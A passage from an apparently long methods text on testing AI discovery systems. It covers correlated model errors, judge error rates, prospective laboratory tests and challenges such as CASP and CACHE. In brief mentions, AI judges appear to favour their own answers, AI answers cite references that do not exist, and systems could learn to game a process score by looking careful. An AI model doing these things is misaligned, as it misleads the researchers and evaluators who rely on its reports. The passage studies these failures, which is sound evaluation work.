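Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, only 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt. A tester who wants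 a pseudo-oracle should therefore use at least a different model, and preferably a different kind of method.

### Correlated errors among language models

Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed how 71 models on one leaderboard answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random errors.

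Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A stronger checker may therefore be less independent of the system under test than a weaker one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a tester without an answer key wouldn't know which one to believe.

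The effect on an average can be calculated. If k forecasters have errors of equal variance and each pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

times that of a single forecaster. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. With k = 3 the formula gives 0.85, so averaging all three would reduce the variance by only 15%. Independent errors would reduce it by 67%. Adding more models with the same correlation could never reduce it by more than 23%. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

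### How much a second acceptance adds

The same problem arises when several checkers accept or reject a candidate discovery. Suppose 15% of a system's candidates are true, and each checker accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, one checker accepts 135 of the 150 true ones and 85 of the 850 false ones. A candidate it accepts therefore has a 61% chance (135/220) of being true.

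With a second checker, the result depends on the correlation between the two. If each accepts a certain kind of candidate with probability p, and their verdicts on that kind have a correlation of r, both accept it with probability

p² + r × p(1 − p).

With r = 0, both accept 81% of the true candidates (0.9²) and 1% of the false ones (0.1²). With r = 0.5, both accept 85.5% of the true candidates (0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09) and 5.5% of the false ones (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09).

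| Accepted by | True candidates | False candidates | Chance that an accepted candidate is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 121.5 | 8.5 | 93% |
| Two checkers, errors correlated at 0.5 | 128.3 | 46.8 | 73% |

The correlation has little effect on how many true candidates pass, but it increases the number of false ones that pass more than fivefold. A tester who assumed independence would report 93% confidence when the correct figure was 73%.

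Adding more checkers of the same kind may not help. Suppose the correlation arises because all the checkers base their verdicts on the same feature for a random half of the candidates and judge the other half separately. If five such checkers all accept a candidate, it has a 72% chance of being true, slightly less than with two checkers. With independent errors, the chance would be over 99.9%. The shared feature lets through 5% of the false candidates however many checkers there are, while each extra checker rejects a few more of the true ones.

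The tester has to measure the correlation separately for true and false candidates. Even if two checkers' errors were independent, their verdicts would have a correlation of 0.48 over all 1,000 candidates, because both are usually right. Decoys, which are known to be false, are the most useful for detecting correlated errors. Two independent checkers would both accept about 2 of 200 decoys, while two with a correlation of 0.5 would both accept about 11. Known true candidates separate the two cases less clearly, since independent checkers would both accept about 162 of 200 and correlated ones about 171.

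A less accurate checker can be the better choice if its errors are independent. Suppose the second checker accepts only 80% of true candidates and 20% of false ones, but its errors are independent of the first checker's. Both then accept 108 true candidates and 17 false ones, which gives 86% confidence, compared with 73% from the more accurate but correlated checker. A checker with independent errors is more likely to use a different method and different data, unlike the three RNA predictors, which shared their energy parameters.

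## Using experts and AI models as judges

The two checkers in the last example had known rates of accepting true and false candidates. When the checker is an expert or an AI model reading an argument, those rates are unknown until someone measures them. Testers use such judges anyway, because many candidates have no formal proof and no experiment will settle them soon.

A judge can assess an argument's validity, use of evidence, plausibility and importance before any outcome exists. Suppose the system in the invented antibacterial search nominates a molecule because it should block an enzyme that the bacterium needs. A judge can check whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given and whether the cited papers exist and support them. The judge can also say whether the molecule is likely to get inside the bacterium and whether doctors need a drug that works this way, but a molecule that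 passes all these checks could still fail when tested on bacteria in a dish.

AI judges may be weaker on some of these questions than on others. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI-written reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. A tester who has only a few hours of expert time should probably use them to have novelty and importance judged.

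### Running a panel of judges

Judges should not know which system produced a submission, or whether a person wrote it. Removing the name may not be enough if one system has a recognisable style, so requiring a common format helps.

Evaluators need to write down the criteria before anyone reads a submission. A question such as "Is the claim well supported?" lets each judge apply their own standard. A scale with defined levels makes this less likely. For example, a claim could score 0 if no experiment supports it, 1 if only an uncontrolled experiment supports it, and 2 if a controlled experiment supports it.

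Each judge should submit scores before seeing anyone else's, since agreement means little if the second judge has read the first judge's opinion. The tester should keep the separate scores as well as the average. Scores of 6 and 6 out of 10 have the same average as scores of 2 and 10, but the judge who gave the 2 may have noticed a fatal flaw. If the judges discuss the idea and change their scores, the tester should keep both the original and revised scores.

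### Four AI judges and 82 open problems

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to mark attempts at 82 unsolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Seven AI systems each had up to 12 hours per problem, without internet access, to submit one answer. Four AI models then reviewed all 574 submissions without reference solutions.

Each judge first listed what a solution had to establish, then checked the assumptions, the decisive steps and any important calculations. It had to grade the argument as written, without filling in missing steps. Submissions that established something new but left part of the problem open counted as partial.

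A formula by the chemist Linus Pauling estimates how many ways there are to put an arrow on every link of a network so that equal numbers of arrows enter and leave each point. One problem is whether the formula's error disappears as the number of links per point grows, whatever the size of the network. Qwen3.8-Max proved this only for networks that are not too large relative to the number of links per point. GPT-6 Astra gave a limit on the error that doesn't depend on the network's size, and all four judges accepted its solution.

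They often disagreed about other problems. The table gives the number of submissions that each judge accepted as full solutions.

| Judge | GPT-6 Astra (82 submissions) | GPT-5.6 Sol (82) | Five other systems (410) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9 | 5 | 22 |

Astra's success rate is therefore 18% or 11% depending on the judge, with an average of 14%. All four judges accepted eight of its solutions, and one to three judges accepted another seven. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted all 15. The judges seem to differ mainly in how strictly they judge Astra's work.

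In the last column, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most generous judge of the two OpenAI systems, one of which was itself, and by far the strictest judge of the other five. It may favour solutions that resemble its own, or it may be the best of the four judges and have caught errors in the weaker systems' work that the others missed. The table fits both explanations, and choosing between them would require knowing which solutions were correct.

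The judges disagreed even more about overclaiming, which means asserting more than the argument supports. Kimi K3 found it in 13 of GLM-5.3's 82 submissions, while GLM-5.3 found it in 59 of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 8 but left 57 without a clear verdict. All four judges found little overclaiming by Astra, with counts from 0 to 7. The gap between 13 and 59 on the same documents suggests that the judges understood the criterion differently.

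Li and colleagues state that their results are model judgments and that experts still need to establish whether the solutions are correct and new. They also warn that the judges may share errors, so agreement between them cannot be used to estimate how often they accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. The eight unanimous verdicts are a sensible place for experts to start, but they do not yet count as eight discoveries.

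### Correcting a success rate for judge error

Judge error matters most when few solutions are correct. Let t be the true share of correct solutions, s the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts. The observed success rate, o, includes accepted solutions of both kinds:

o = s × t + f × (1 − t).

Collecting the terms in t gives o − f = t × (s − f), and therefore

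t = (o − f)/(s − f).

Suppose a judge accepts 14% of a system's solutions, and is known to accept 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The true success rate is

(0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%.

For example, if 50 of 1,000 solutions are correct, the judge accepts 45 of them and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, for a total of 140. The observed rate of 14% is nearly three times the true rate of 5%, and only about a third of the accepted solutions are correct.

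The answer depends heavily on how often the judge accepts wrong solutions:

| Wrong solutions accepted | True success rate if the judge accepts 14% overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.6% |
| 5% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 14% | 0% |

The share of correct solutions that the judge accepts matters much less. If the judge accepted only 70% of them instead of 90%, the 5% would rise to 6.7%. A tester with limited time should therefore concentrate on measuring f.

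The 14% in this example matches Astra's average, but the 5% is not an estimate of Astra's true success rate, because nobody has measured the four judges' error rates. The results for the other six systems do give a rough upper limit on how often the judges accepted those systems' wrong solutions. Each judge accepted between 3.0% and 6.5% of the six systems' 492 submissions, so even if every acceptance was a mistake, no judge accepted more than about 6.5% of the wrong ones. If the same limits applied to Astra, and the judges accepted 90% of correct solutions, its true success rate would be at least about 6% based on the two strictest judges' verdicts and 17% based on GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the true rate could be lower if the judges accept more of Astra's wrong solutions, which may be more convincing because it is a stronger system.

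### Measuring how often judges are wrong

To measure s and f, a tester needs solutions that are already known to be right or wrong. Proofs that a proof assistant has verified can supply the right ones, once someone has rewritten them as ordinary text. The wrong ones should be subtly wrong, since a judge that spots obvious nonsense may still miss a small gap. Li and colleagues list typical faults in real submissions that a tester can copy:

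- treating a result that depends on an unproved assumption as if it were unconditional;
- checking a finite number of cases and claiming infinitely many;
- leaving an exceptional case out of a classification that claims to be complete.

Genuine failed attempts are better still, because invented errors, like planted molecules, can be too easy to find. The tester should mix the known right and wrong solutions into the real submissions.

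A correction based on a small test set is very uncertain. If a judge accepts 20 of 200 wrong solutions, f could plausibly be from 6% to 15%. With an observed rate of 14%, the true success rate could then be from 0% to about 9%. If the judge accepted the same share of 2,000 wrong solutions, the range for the true success rate would narrow to between 3% and 7%. These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the observed 14%, which is large for a benchmark of 82 problems.

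Li and colleagues propose that experts review a sample of submissions to their benchmark without seeing the judges' verdicts. The sample would include submissions that every judge accepted, some that the judges disagreed on, and some that every judge rejected. Testers need the rejected submissions to find out how many correct solutions the judges turned away.

Expert judges need testing too. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes an experiment in which specialists with doctoral-level training checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden some claims with known answers among the others, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. Checking one claim could require reading several long papers and combining information from them.

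The specialists did much better when they had a specific dispute to settle. An AI fact-checker challenged existing verdicts with evidence and a written argument, and an expert compared each challenge with the original reasoning. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. This is a good reason to give experts two opposing cases instead of asking them to judge a claim from scratch. However, this format makes experts depend on the evidence the AI presents, so the hidden claims should include some on which the AI is confidently wrong.

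### Unanswered questions with community checking

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined AI judges with human checking. They selected 500 questions from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Each question had to be at least two years old and have many views and votes but no answers. The topics ranged from mathematics to science fiction.

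An AI judge screened each answer in three stages. It first worked out what question the answer seemed to address and compared this with the actual question. Then it looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally it judged whether the answer was correct and complete. It repeated each stage three times and rejected the answer if any verdict was negative.

Because the real questions had no known answers, Nie and colleagues measured the error rates of their judges on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions that do. The percentages they report imply these counts:

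| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple prompt | 59 of 65 | 386 of 435 | 13% |
| o3 with the three-stage procedure | 22 of 64 | 49 of 432 | 31% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both using the procedure and both accepting | 16 of 65 | 24 of 435 | 40% |

The first judge accepted 91% of correct answers and 89% of wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. The strictest judge assessed 85.4% of the answers correctly, but rejecting every answer would have been correct 87% of the time. A report on a judge should therefore give s and f separately instead of a single accuracy figure. All these models are old, and current ones may judge much better.

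Simple judges also favoured particular systems. Gemini overrated its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's. When Nie and colleagues had six judges each rank the systems, the judges put four different systems first. The three-stage procedure removed most of the bias, and its ranking matched the true one.

They used that procedure, running on o3, to screen answers to the 500 unanswered questions. The best system, o3-pro, passed on 15% of them. The error rates in the table, where s is 34.4% and f is 11.3%, can't reliably correct this figure. The other seven systems all passed on fewer than 9% of the questions, which is below f, so the formula gives them negative success rates. The judge must have accepted wrong answers less often on these questions than on the exam. Error rates measured on one kind of material can be badly wrong for another, so the tester should use known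 cases that resemble the real ones as closely as possible.

At least one answer passed the screening for 144 of the 500 questions. Experts and the people who had asked the questions were able to check 91 of these, and found correct answers to 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the AI judge had not detected. The true success rate is probably higher than 10 out of 91, because wrong answers are easier to settle than correct ones and so were more likely to be checked. Depending on the 53 unchecked questions, the share with a correct answer could range from 10/144 (7%) to 63/144 (44%).

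Checking continues on a public website, where visitors can rate answers for correctness and state how confident they are. Verdicts can change as more experts see an answer, but this depends on enough of them volunteering.

### Judging research ideas before and after the work

Unlike a judge of a proof, who can read the whole argument, a judge of a research idea has to guess how the experiments will turn out. In an early study by Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-generated ideas for research on language models as more novel than ideas by human experts, without knowing which were which. The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether these judgments would last. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 expert researchers an AI or human idea to carry out, and reviewers then scored the finished projects.

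*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in the average scores, which are on a 10-point scale:

| Quality | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work, the AI ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although this difference was too small to rule out chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more on all four qualities, and the difference in the size of the fall was statistically significant for each.

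Some of the fall may come from selection, since the AI ideas had passed through an automatic ranking that would tend to favour overrated ones. This could explain why the AI ideas lost their lead, but it would not by itself put them behind. Reviewers in the second round could also see the experimental results, whereas those in the first had to speculate about them. A tester who had stopped after the first round would have concluded that the AI produced better ideas, so scores for ideas that have not been carried out are weak evidence that a system can make discoveries.

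In an audit of Kosmos, the AI scientist mentioned earlier, its developers had independent scientists check 102 statements from its reports. The scientists judged 79% of the statements accurate overall, including 85% of those based on data analysis and 82% of those about the literature, but only 58% of interpretations that combined the two. They could check an analysis by repeating it and a literature claim by reading the papers, but they had no such direct check for interpretations, which are also where a new discovery is most likely to appear. The overall figure therefore overstates the reliability of the reports' most important statements. Unlike the study by Si and colleagues, the audit did not test statements against later experiments, so some of the interpretations that the scientists accepted may still turn out to be false.

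### Scoring the process instead of the result

A judge can examine how a system reached its conclusion even when the outcome will not be known for years. Apodex's measure, HDS6, scores the record of a run on whether the system used its tools properly, repaired its errors, considered alternative explanations, stayed consistent, supported its claims with evidence and stated the scope of its conclusions.

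Wang and colleagues divide these six qualities into 25 smaller items, each scored 0, 1 or 2 according to written descriptions for the task. When the task is to predict whether a virus shell is viable, for example, a claim about a model's accuracy scores 0 if the system never tested the model on held-out data, 1 if it tested the model but didn't compare the result with simple baselines, and 2 if it did both. One AI model proposes a score and quotes the steps that justify it. A second model makes the strongest case for a different score, and a third settles any remaining disagreement. The judges aren't told which system they are scoring or whether its answer was right.

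HDS6 can locate faults that a final score can't. In one task, a system had to estimate how many valuable documents a set of sources contained by reading small samples. Its stated method was capture–recapture, but it instead assumed that each source held about 100 documents. The three sources it sampled actually held 451, 463 and 1,498. Its final estimate was 108, when the true number was 1,505. The process judge didn't have the right answer, but it still identified the assumed source size as the unsupported step.

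Given this criticism, the system tried again. It made 450 draws from the largest source and found 391 different documents, of which 336 appeared once and 51 appeared twice. A standard formula for estimating the total, including documents not yet seen, gives

391 + 336²/(2 × 51) ≈ 1,498.

This is almost exactly right for that source. The much better process also led to a better overall estimate, but at 2,471 it was still 64% too high.

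Across 409 runs with known outcomes, the rank correlation between HDS6 and the outcome score was 0.51, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.65 for tasks in training and running language models, but only 0.24 for the design of virus shells. Process scores are most useful in fields like biology, where outcomes are slow to arrive, but a correlation of 0.24 is too weak to predict which designs will work.

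Some of the agreement may also come from overlap between the two measures. In a clinical reporting task, two runs submitted identical, correct numbers, but one got an outcome score of 0.83 and the other, which listed the patients behind every figure, got 0.95. The outcome score therefore rewarded good documentation, which HDS6 also rewards.

Another objection is that systems could learn to look careful. Listing rival explanations and limitations takes little effort, so a developer who trains a system to score well on HDS6 may get more of both without better research. Checking quotations against the log makes evidence harder to invent, but it can't show whether the system seriously considered the alternatives it listed. Testers should therefore keep the exact criteria from developers and regularly check that high scores still go with good outcomes.

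Apodex also uses HDS6 to improve results. Wang and colleagues took 434 runs with low process scores, gave the system a note about the faults in each, and ran the task again. Outcome scores, which range from 0 to 1, rose by 0.155 on average; 204 runs improved and 86 got worse. But runs chosen for their low scores would probably improve somewhat on a second attempt anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group, which would have required repeating the same tasks without the notes.

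## Testing a sample of candidates in the world

A judge can find a gap in an argument, but establishing that a molecule stops a bacterium from growing requires testing them together in a dish. Few laboratories have the resources to do this with every candidate, so a tester has to choose which ones to measure and work out what the results imply about the rest.

The test is prospective if the tester fixes the predictions before the outcome exists, or at least before anyone involved knows it. Training data cannot contain a measurement that nobody has made, so a prospective test avoids the worst of the contamination that weakens rediscovery tests. Related results may still have helped the system, as they help human scientists.

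### Designing the test

A prospective test has six steps:

1. Seal the predictions. The system submits its full ranking, so that the tester has its verdict on the molecules it rejected as well as on those it nominated.
2. Choose the sample by a rule written in advance. A random-number generator should pick the molecules, not the team.
3. Add molecules that the system did not nominate. These include rejected molecules, the choices of a baseline method, and a few molecules with known results to show whether the assay works.
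4. Blind the people who take the measurements. With coded samples in mixed order, they can't give a nominated molecule a second chance after a borderline reading.
5. Fix the threshold for success.
6. Publish every outcome, including molecules that nobody could make and readings that nobody could interpret.

A hit rate means little without its threshold because the definition of a "hit" varies across drug discovery papers, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). One group accepted molecules that worked at concentrations below 300 micromolar in its first campaign, 200 in its second and 150 in its third. A threshold of 1 micromolar would be 1/300 of the first.

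Missing outcomes can distort a result too. Suppose a tester samples 50 molecules, the supplier fails to make 10, and 8 of the other 40 are active. The hit rate among the 40 tested molecules is 20%, but the rate for the full sample could be from 16% (8/50) to 36% (18/50). Molecules that are hard to make are often unusual, so the tester shouldn't assume that they have the same hit rate as the rest.

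### 120 nominations and 80 rejected molecules

In the invented antibacterial search, the system nominated 1,000 of the 100,000 molecules, and the laboratory can test 200. The tester randomly picks 120 of the nominations and 80 of the 99,000 rejected molecules. Of the 120 nominations tested, 18 (15%) are active.

A standard formula for the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p in n tests, its limits are

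[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.15 and n = 120, the interval runs from about 10% to 22%. The full list of 1,000 therefore contains about 150 active molecules, and plausibly between 100 and 220. To halve the width of the interval, the tester would need about four times as many tests.

The precision estimated from the planted controls was 30%, twice the measured figure. The most likely reason is that the controls were too easy. If 850 of the nominations are inactive, the system nominated 0.85% of the library's 99,500 inactive molecules, compared with 0.70% of the decoys. This small difference is enough to halve the precision. Chance may also have contributed, because the estimate from the controls had a range of 12% to 46%. Either way, the tester should prefer the new figure because it comes from the nominations themselves.

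None of the 80 rejected molecules is active, which is much weaker evidence than it seems. If a share p of the rejected molecules were active, the chance of finding none in n tests would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest share that the result leaves plausible. For small p, the answer is close to

p = 3/n.

With n = 80 this is 3.75%, or about 3,700 missed active molecules among the 99,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the laboratory would need 3/0.001 = 3,000 tests with no hits, and even that would allow 99 missed molecules. Such a result would also be very unlikely. If the library contains 500 active molecules and the system nominated 150 of them, 350 remain, and 3,000 random tests would find about 11.

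The laboratory's earlier random sample of 2,000 molecules had already suggested that the library contains no more than about 920 active ones, so the 80 tests add almost nothing to the estimate of recall. They are still a useful check on the assay, because if a contaminated plate had made many of the rejected molecules look active, the tester would have known not to trust the 18 hits. To find out whether the cut-off was too strict, a tester could draw the rejected molecules from just below it, where missed discoveries are likely to be more common.

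### Random samples and top-ranked candidates

Laboratories usually prefer to test the highest-ranked nominations. If the top 100 of 1,000 nominations contain 40 active molecules and the other 900 contain 110, testing the top 100 would find 40, while testing a random 100 would find about 15. Testing the top 100 is better for a laboratory that only wants new drugs, though top-ranked molecules are often closely related, so the 40 hits may amount to only a few distinct discoveries.

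But the 40% applies only to the top 100. Anyone who applied it to the whole list would expect 400 active molecules instead of 150.

The tester can get some of both benefits by splitting the sample. Suppose 60 tests on the top 100 find 24 active molecules, and 60 tests on the other 900 find 7. Adding them up gives 31/120, or 26%, which is too high because the top of the list has far more than its share of the tests. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives

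0.1 × 24/60 + 0.9 × 7/60 = 14.5%,

which is close to the true 15%. The split has to be in the plan, and the tester still has to choose at random within each group.

### Limiting the share of false picks

Random sampling measures a list after the system has made it. With conformal selection, the tester first sets a limit on the average share of false picks, and the method then determines how long the list can be. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) notes that an accurate ranking does not by itself guarantee that the limit will be met. Jin and Candès introduced the method in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), and it works with any model that gives each molecule a score.

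One simple version needs a calibration set of n molecules that are known to be inactive and that the model has never seen. For each untested molecule, the tester counts how many of the n score at least as high. If the count is k, the molecule's p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).

An inactive molecule from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 molecules, so it has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 1% or less.

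The tester then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to set the length of the list. If the library has m molecules, and nearly all are inactive, about m × p of them will get a p-value of p or less by luck. The procedure finds the longest list for which this number is no more than the permitted share of the list.

In the invented search, 70 of the 10,000 decoys scored at least as high as the molecule ranked 1,000th. That molecule's p-value is therefore 71/10,001 = 0.0071, and about 710 inactive molecules should score that well. A tester who accepts an average of 71% false picks can use the whole list of 1,000. A limit of 50% would require a shorter list. A list of 200 would just meet that limit if only 9 decoys scored at least as high as the molecule ranked 200th, because its p-value would be 10/10,001 and about 100 inactive molecules should score that well.

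The guarantee depends on the calibration molecules being a fair sample of the inactive molecules in the library. The invented decoys apparently weren't, since 85% of the sampled nominations were inactive, not 71%. A random sample of the library would be safer, but the laboratory has only 1,990 known inactive molecules of that kind, and the system has already learned from them. If the laboratory had set aside half of them for calibration, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/996. About 100 inactive molecules should score that well, so with a limit of 10% the method would have to select at least 1,000 molecules or none.

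Another version divides by the size of the whole calibration set, including the active molecules. Suppose half of 1,000 calibration molecules are active, and 5 of the inactive ones outscore a candidate. This version gives 6/1,001, or 0.6%, whereas comparing the candidate with only the inactive molecules would give 6/501, or 1.2%. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* reports that the limit still holds for this version if inactive molecules are at least as common in the calibration set as in the library and their scores have the same distribution in both.

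Even when every assumption holds, the limit applies only to the average false share over many repetitions. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) distinguishes this average from the false share of the particular list a laboratory pays for. An average of 10% could come from nine lists with no false picks and one with only false picks. The tester also has to choose the limit before seeing the results, unless they use a method that allows a later choice, such as the one in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026).

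### Predicting unreleased protein structures

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run prospective tests every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the design, in which laboratories tell the organisers about protein structures they have not yet released. The organisers publish only the sequences, research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing which group made each prediction. The rules of the 2026 round bar assessors from competing in the category they judge (CASP, 2026). The measurements add little to the cost of the test, because laboratories were making them anyway.

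*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 round, in which 110 groups made over 128,000 submissions for 101 targets. For single proteins, the best predictions were usually as close to the measured structure as experimental error allows. An assessor used predictions to suggest improvements to three experimental structures, so a tester shouldn't assume that a measurement is perfectly accurate.

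RNA structures were much harder to predict. Almost all predictions were poor when no related structure was available to copy, and AI methods did no better than traditional ones.

For predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins, the organisers also ran AlphaFold3 and a traditional docking program, AutoDock Vina, as baselines. AlphaFold3 beat every group that took part, which a ranking of the groups alone would not have shown. Specialists usually count a prediction as successful if its atoms are within 2.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions on average. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing what to make next would need accuracy of about 1 ångström, which only about half of AlphaFold3's predictions achieved.

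The groups were less successful at predicting how strongly the molecules bind. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was only 0.42, so the predictions put about 71% of pairs in the right order. Giving the groups the measured structures did not improve the predictions.

A prospective test can still consist mostly of familiar problems. Many of the small molecules shared fragments with molecules in public databases, and only one target came from a search for new classes of molecule. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite research in which performance fell dramatically on new kinds of complex. The question can also include information that a working scientist may not have. Earlier rounds told groups how many copies of each protein a complex contained. When the organisers first withheld these numbers in 2024, many groups still worked them out for about 70% of targets.

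The 2026 round concentrated on areas where AI had done badly, such as antibodies bound to their targets. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including one for immune complexes. The information comes from the centre itself and includes ranks but no scores, so it does not show whether the predictions were accurate enough to use.

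*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) groups CASP with CAPRI and SAMPL, which also withhold measurements while teams submit predictions. It contrasts these with recent benchmarks in which a language model makes its prediction in a single pass without tools. Those benchmarks measure the model's recall and reasoning, but not its ability to gather new evidence.

### Finding molecules that bind to drug targets

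In CASP, the organisers choose the questions, but a system searching for drugs also has to choose which molecules to measure. The CACHE challenges test this skill. Conscience, a Canadian non-profit, runs them with laboratories at the Structural Genomics Consortium.

*CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which each team chooses up to 100 molecules from a commercial catalogue, predicting that they will bind to a given protein. The laboratory buys and tests them. A team with a promising result then picks up to 50 similar molecules for a second round. If several of these also bind, the original result is unlikely to have been caused by a bad batch. A committee of industry experts scores the results.

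In the third challenge, 23 teams looked for molecules that bind to part of a coronavirus protein. The laboratory tested 1,739 molecules, and 302 gave a positive or ambiguous result in the first assay. After further tests, including a second assay that works on a different principle, 28 molecules from nine teams remained.

The results for CACHE's fourth and fifth challenges and the first round of its sixth come from the organisers.

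| Challenge | Molecules tested | Possible activity | Confirmed | What confirmation meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1,739 | 302 | 28 (1.6%) | Binding at a range of concentrations in a second kind of assay |
| Fourth | 1,688 | 46 | 2 (0.1%) | Clear evidence of binding after both rounds |
| Fifth | 1,455 | 147 | 13 (0.9%) | Blocking the protein's function, at least weakly |
| Sixth | 1,344 | 29 | 1 (0.07%) | Binding in three kinds of assay |

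In the sixth challenge, counting every molecule with possible activity would have raised the overall hit rate from 0.07% to 2.2%. Even a confirmed binder may not do what its designers want. In the fifth challenge, 44 of the 147 molecules with possible activity went forward based on more detailed binding tests. The organisers expected all 44 to block the protein, but only 13 did so in a test on cells, all weakly or very weakly.

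Assays also miss molecules that bind. In the third challenge, Herasymenko and colleagues also soaked every molecule into crystals of the protein and found 44 that bound. Only 22 of these had shown clear binding in the second assay. When the laboratory tested all 44 again, it recovered three more hits.

The teams were also told to find new kinds of molecule. More than 85% of the molecules they submitted to the third challenge were chemically new, but 27 of the 28 hits contained a structure already known from published molecules. No similar molecules were confirmed for the remaining hit, because the ones its team chose for the second round weren't close enough to it. Reporting the novelty of the submissions separately from the number of hits would have made the result look much better than it was.

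CACHE also gives every team the combined list of molecules, without results, and asks which are active, so that all the methods are compared on one library. In the fifth challenge, a team with no hits of its own scored 48.4 on the combined list, while another scored 14.8 for its best hit and zero on the list. Recognising active molecules that others have chosen is evidently a different skill from finding them in a huge catalogue. In the fourth challenge, the organisers abandoned this comparison because only three molecules on the list were active, which made the test too difficult to distinguish good systems from bad ones.

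None of the molecules tested in these challenges was drawn at random from the catalogue, so we can't tell from the hit rates how much better the teams did than chance. In the third challenge, one good hit came from a player of Drugit, an online game about fitting molecules into proteins, although specialist software checked the players' designs before submission.

Conscience (2026) said in August that "no single breakthrough has yet emerged" from the series. Herasymenko and colleagues found that machine learning helped but did not consistently beat methods based on physics. These conclusions concern fairly old systems. The fifth challenge began in December 2023 and its results came out more than two and a half years later, so current AI systems might do considerably better.

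### An AI antibacterial search compared with experts

*MolRSI* (2026) reports a laboratory test of an AI agent that searches for antibacterials. A molecule counted as a hit if 32 micrograms per millilitre or less stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection. Of 107 molecules that the agent selected, 17 were hits (15.9%), compared with 21 of 241 molecules that experts selected (8.7%).

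The Wilson intervals are about 10% to 24% for the agent and 6% to 13% for the experts. The paper does not report a test of the difference. If the two had the same true hit rate, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly 6% of the time, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

The two groups also come from different studies, a weakness that testing more molecules would not fix. The paper applied the same threshold to both groups but does not assume that the laboratories followed the same protocol. A small difference in how a laboratory grows bacteria could change which molecules meet the threshold. A better test would have mixed the agent's and the experts' choices, hidden their origin and tested them all in the same weeks.

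It was reasonable to leave the earlier study's controls out of the experts' total. These controls were molecules with low predicted activity and members of known antibiotic classes, and counting them as the experts' choices would have made the experts' hit rate meaningless.

### Apodex's prospective challenge

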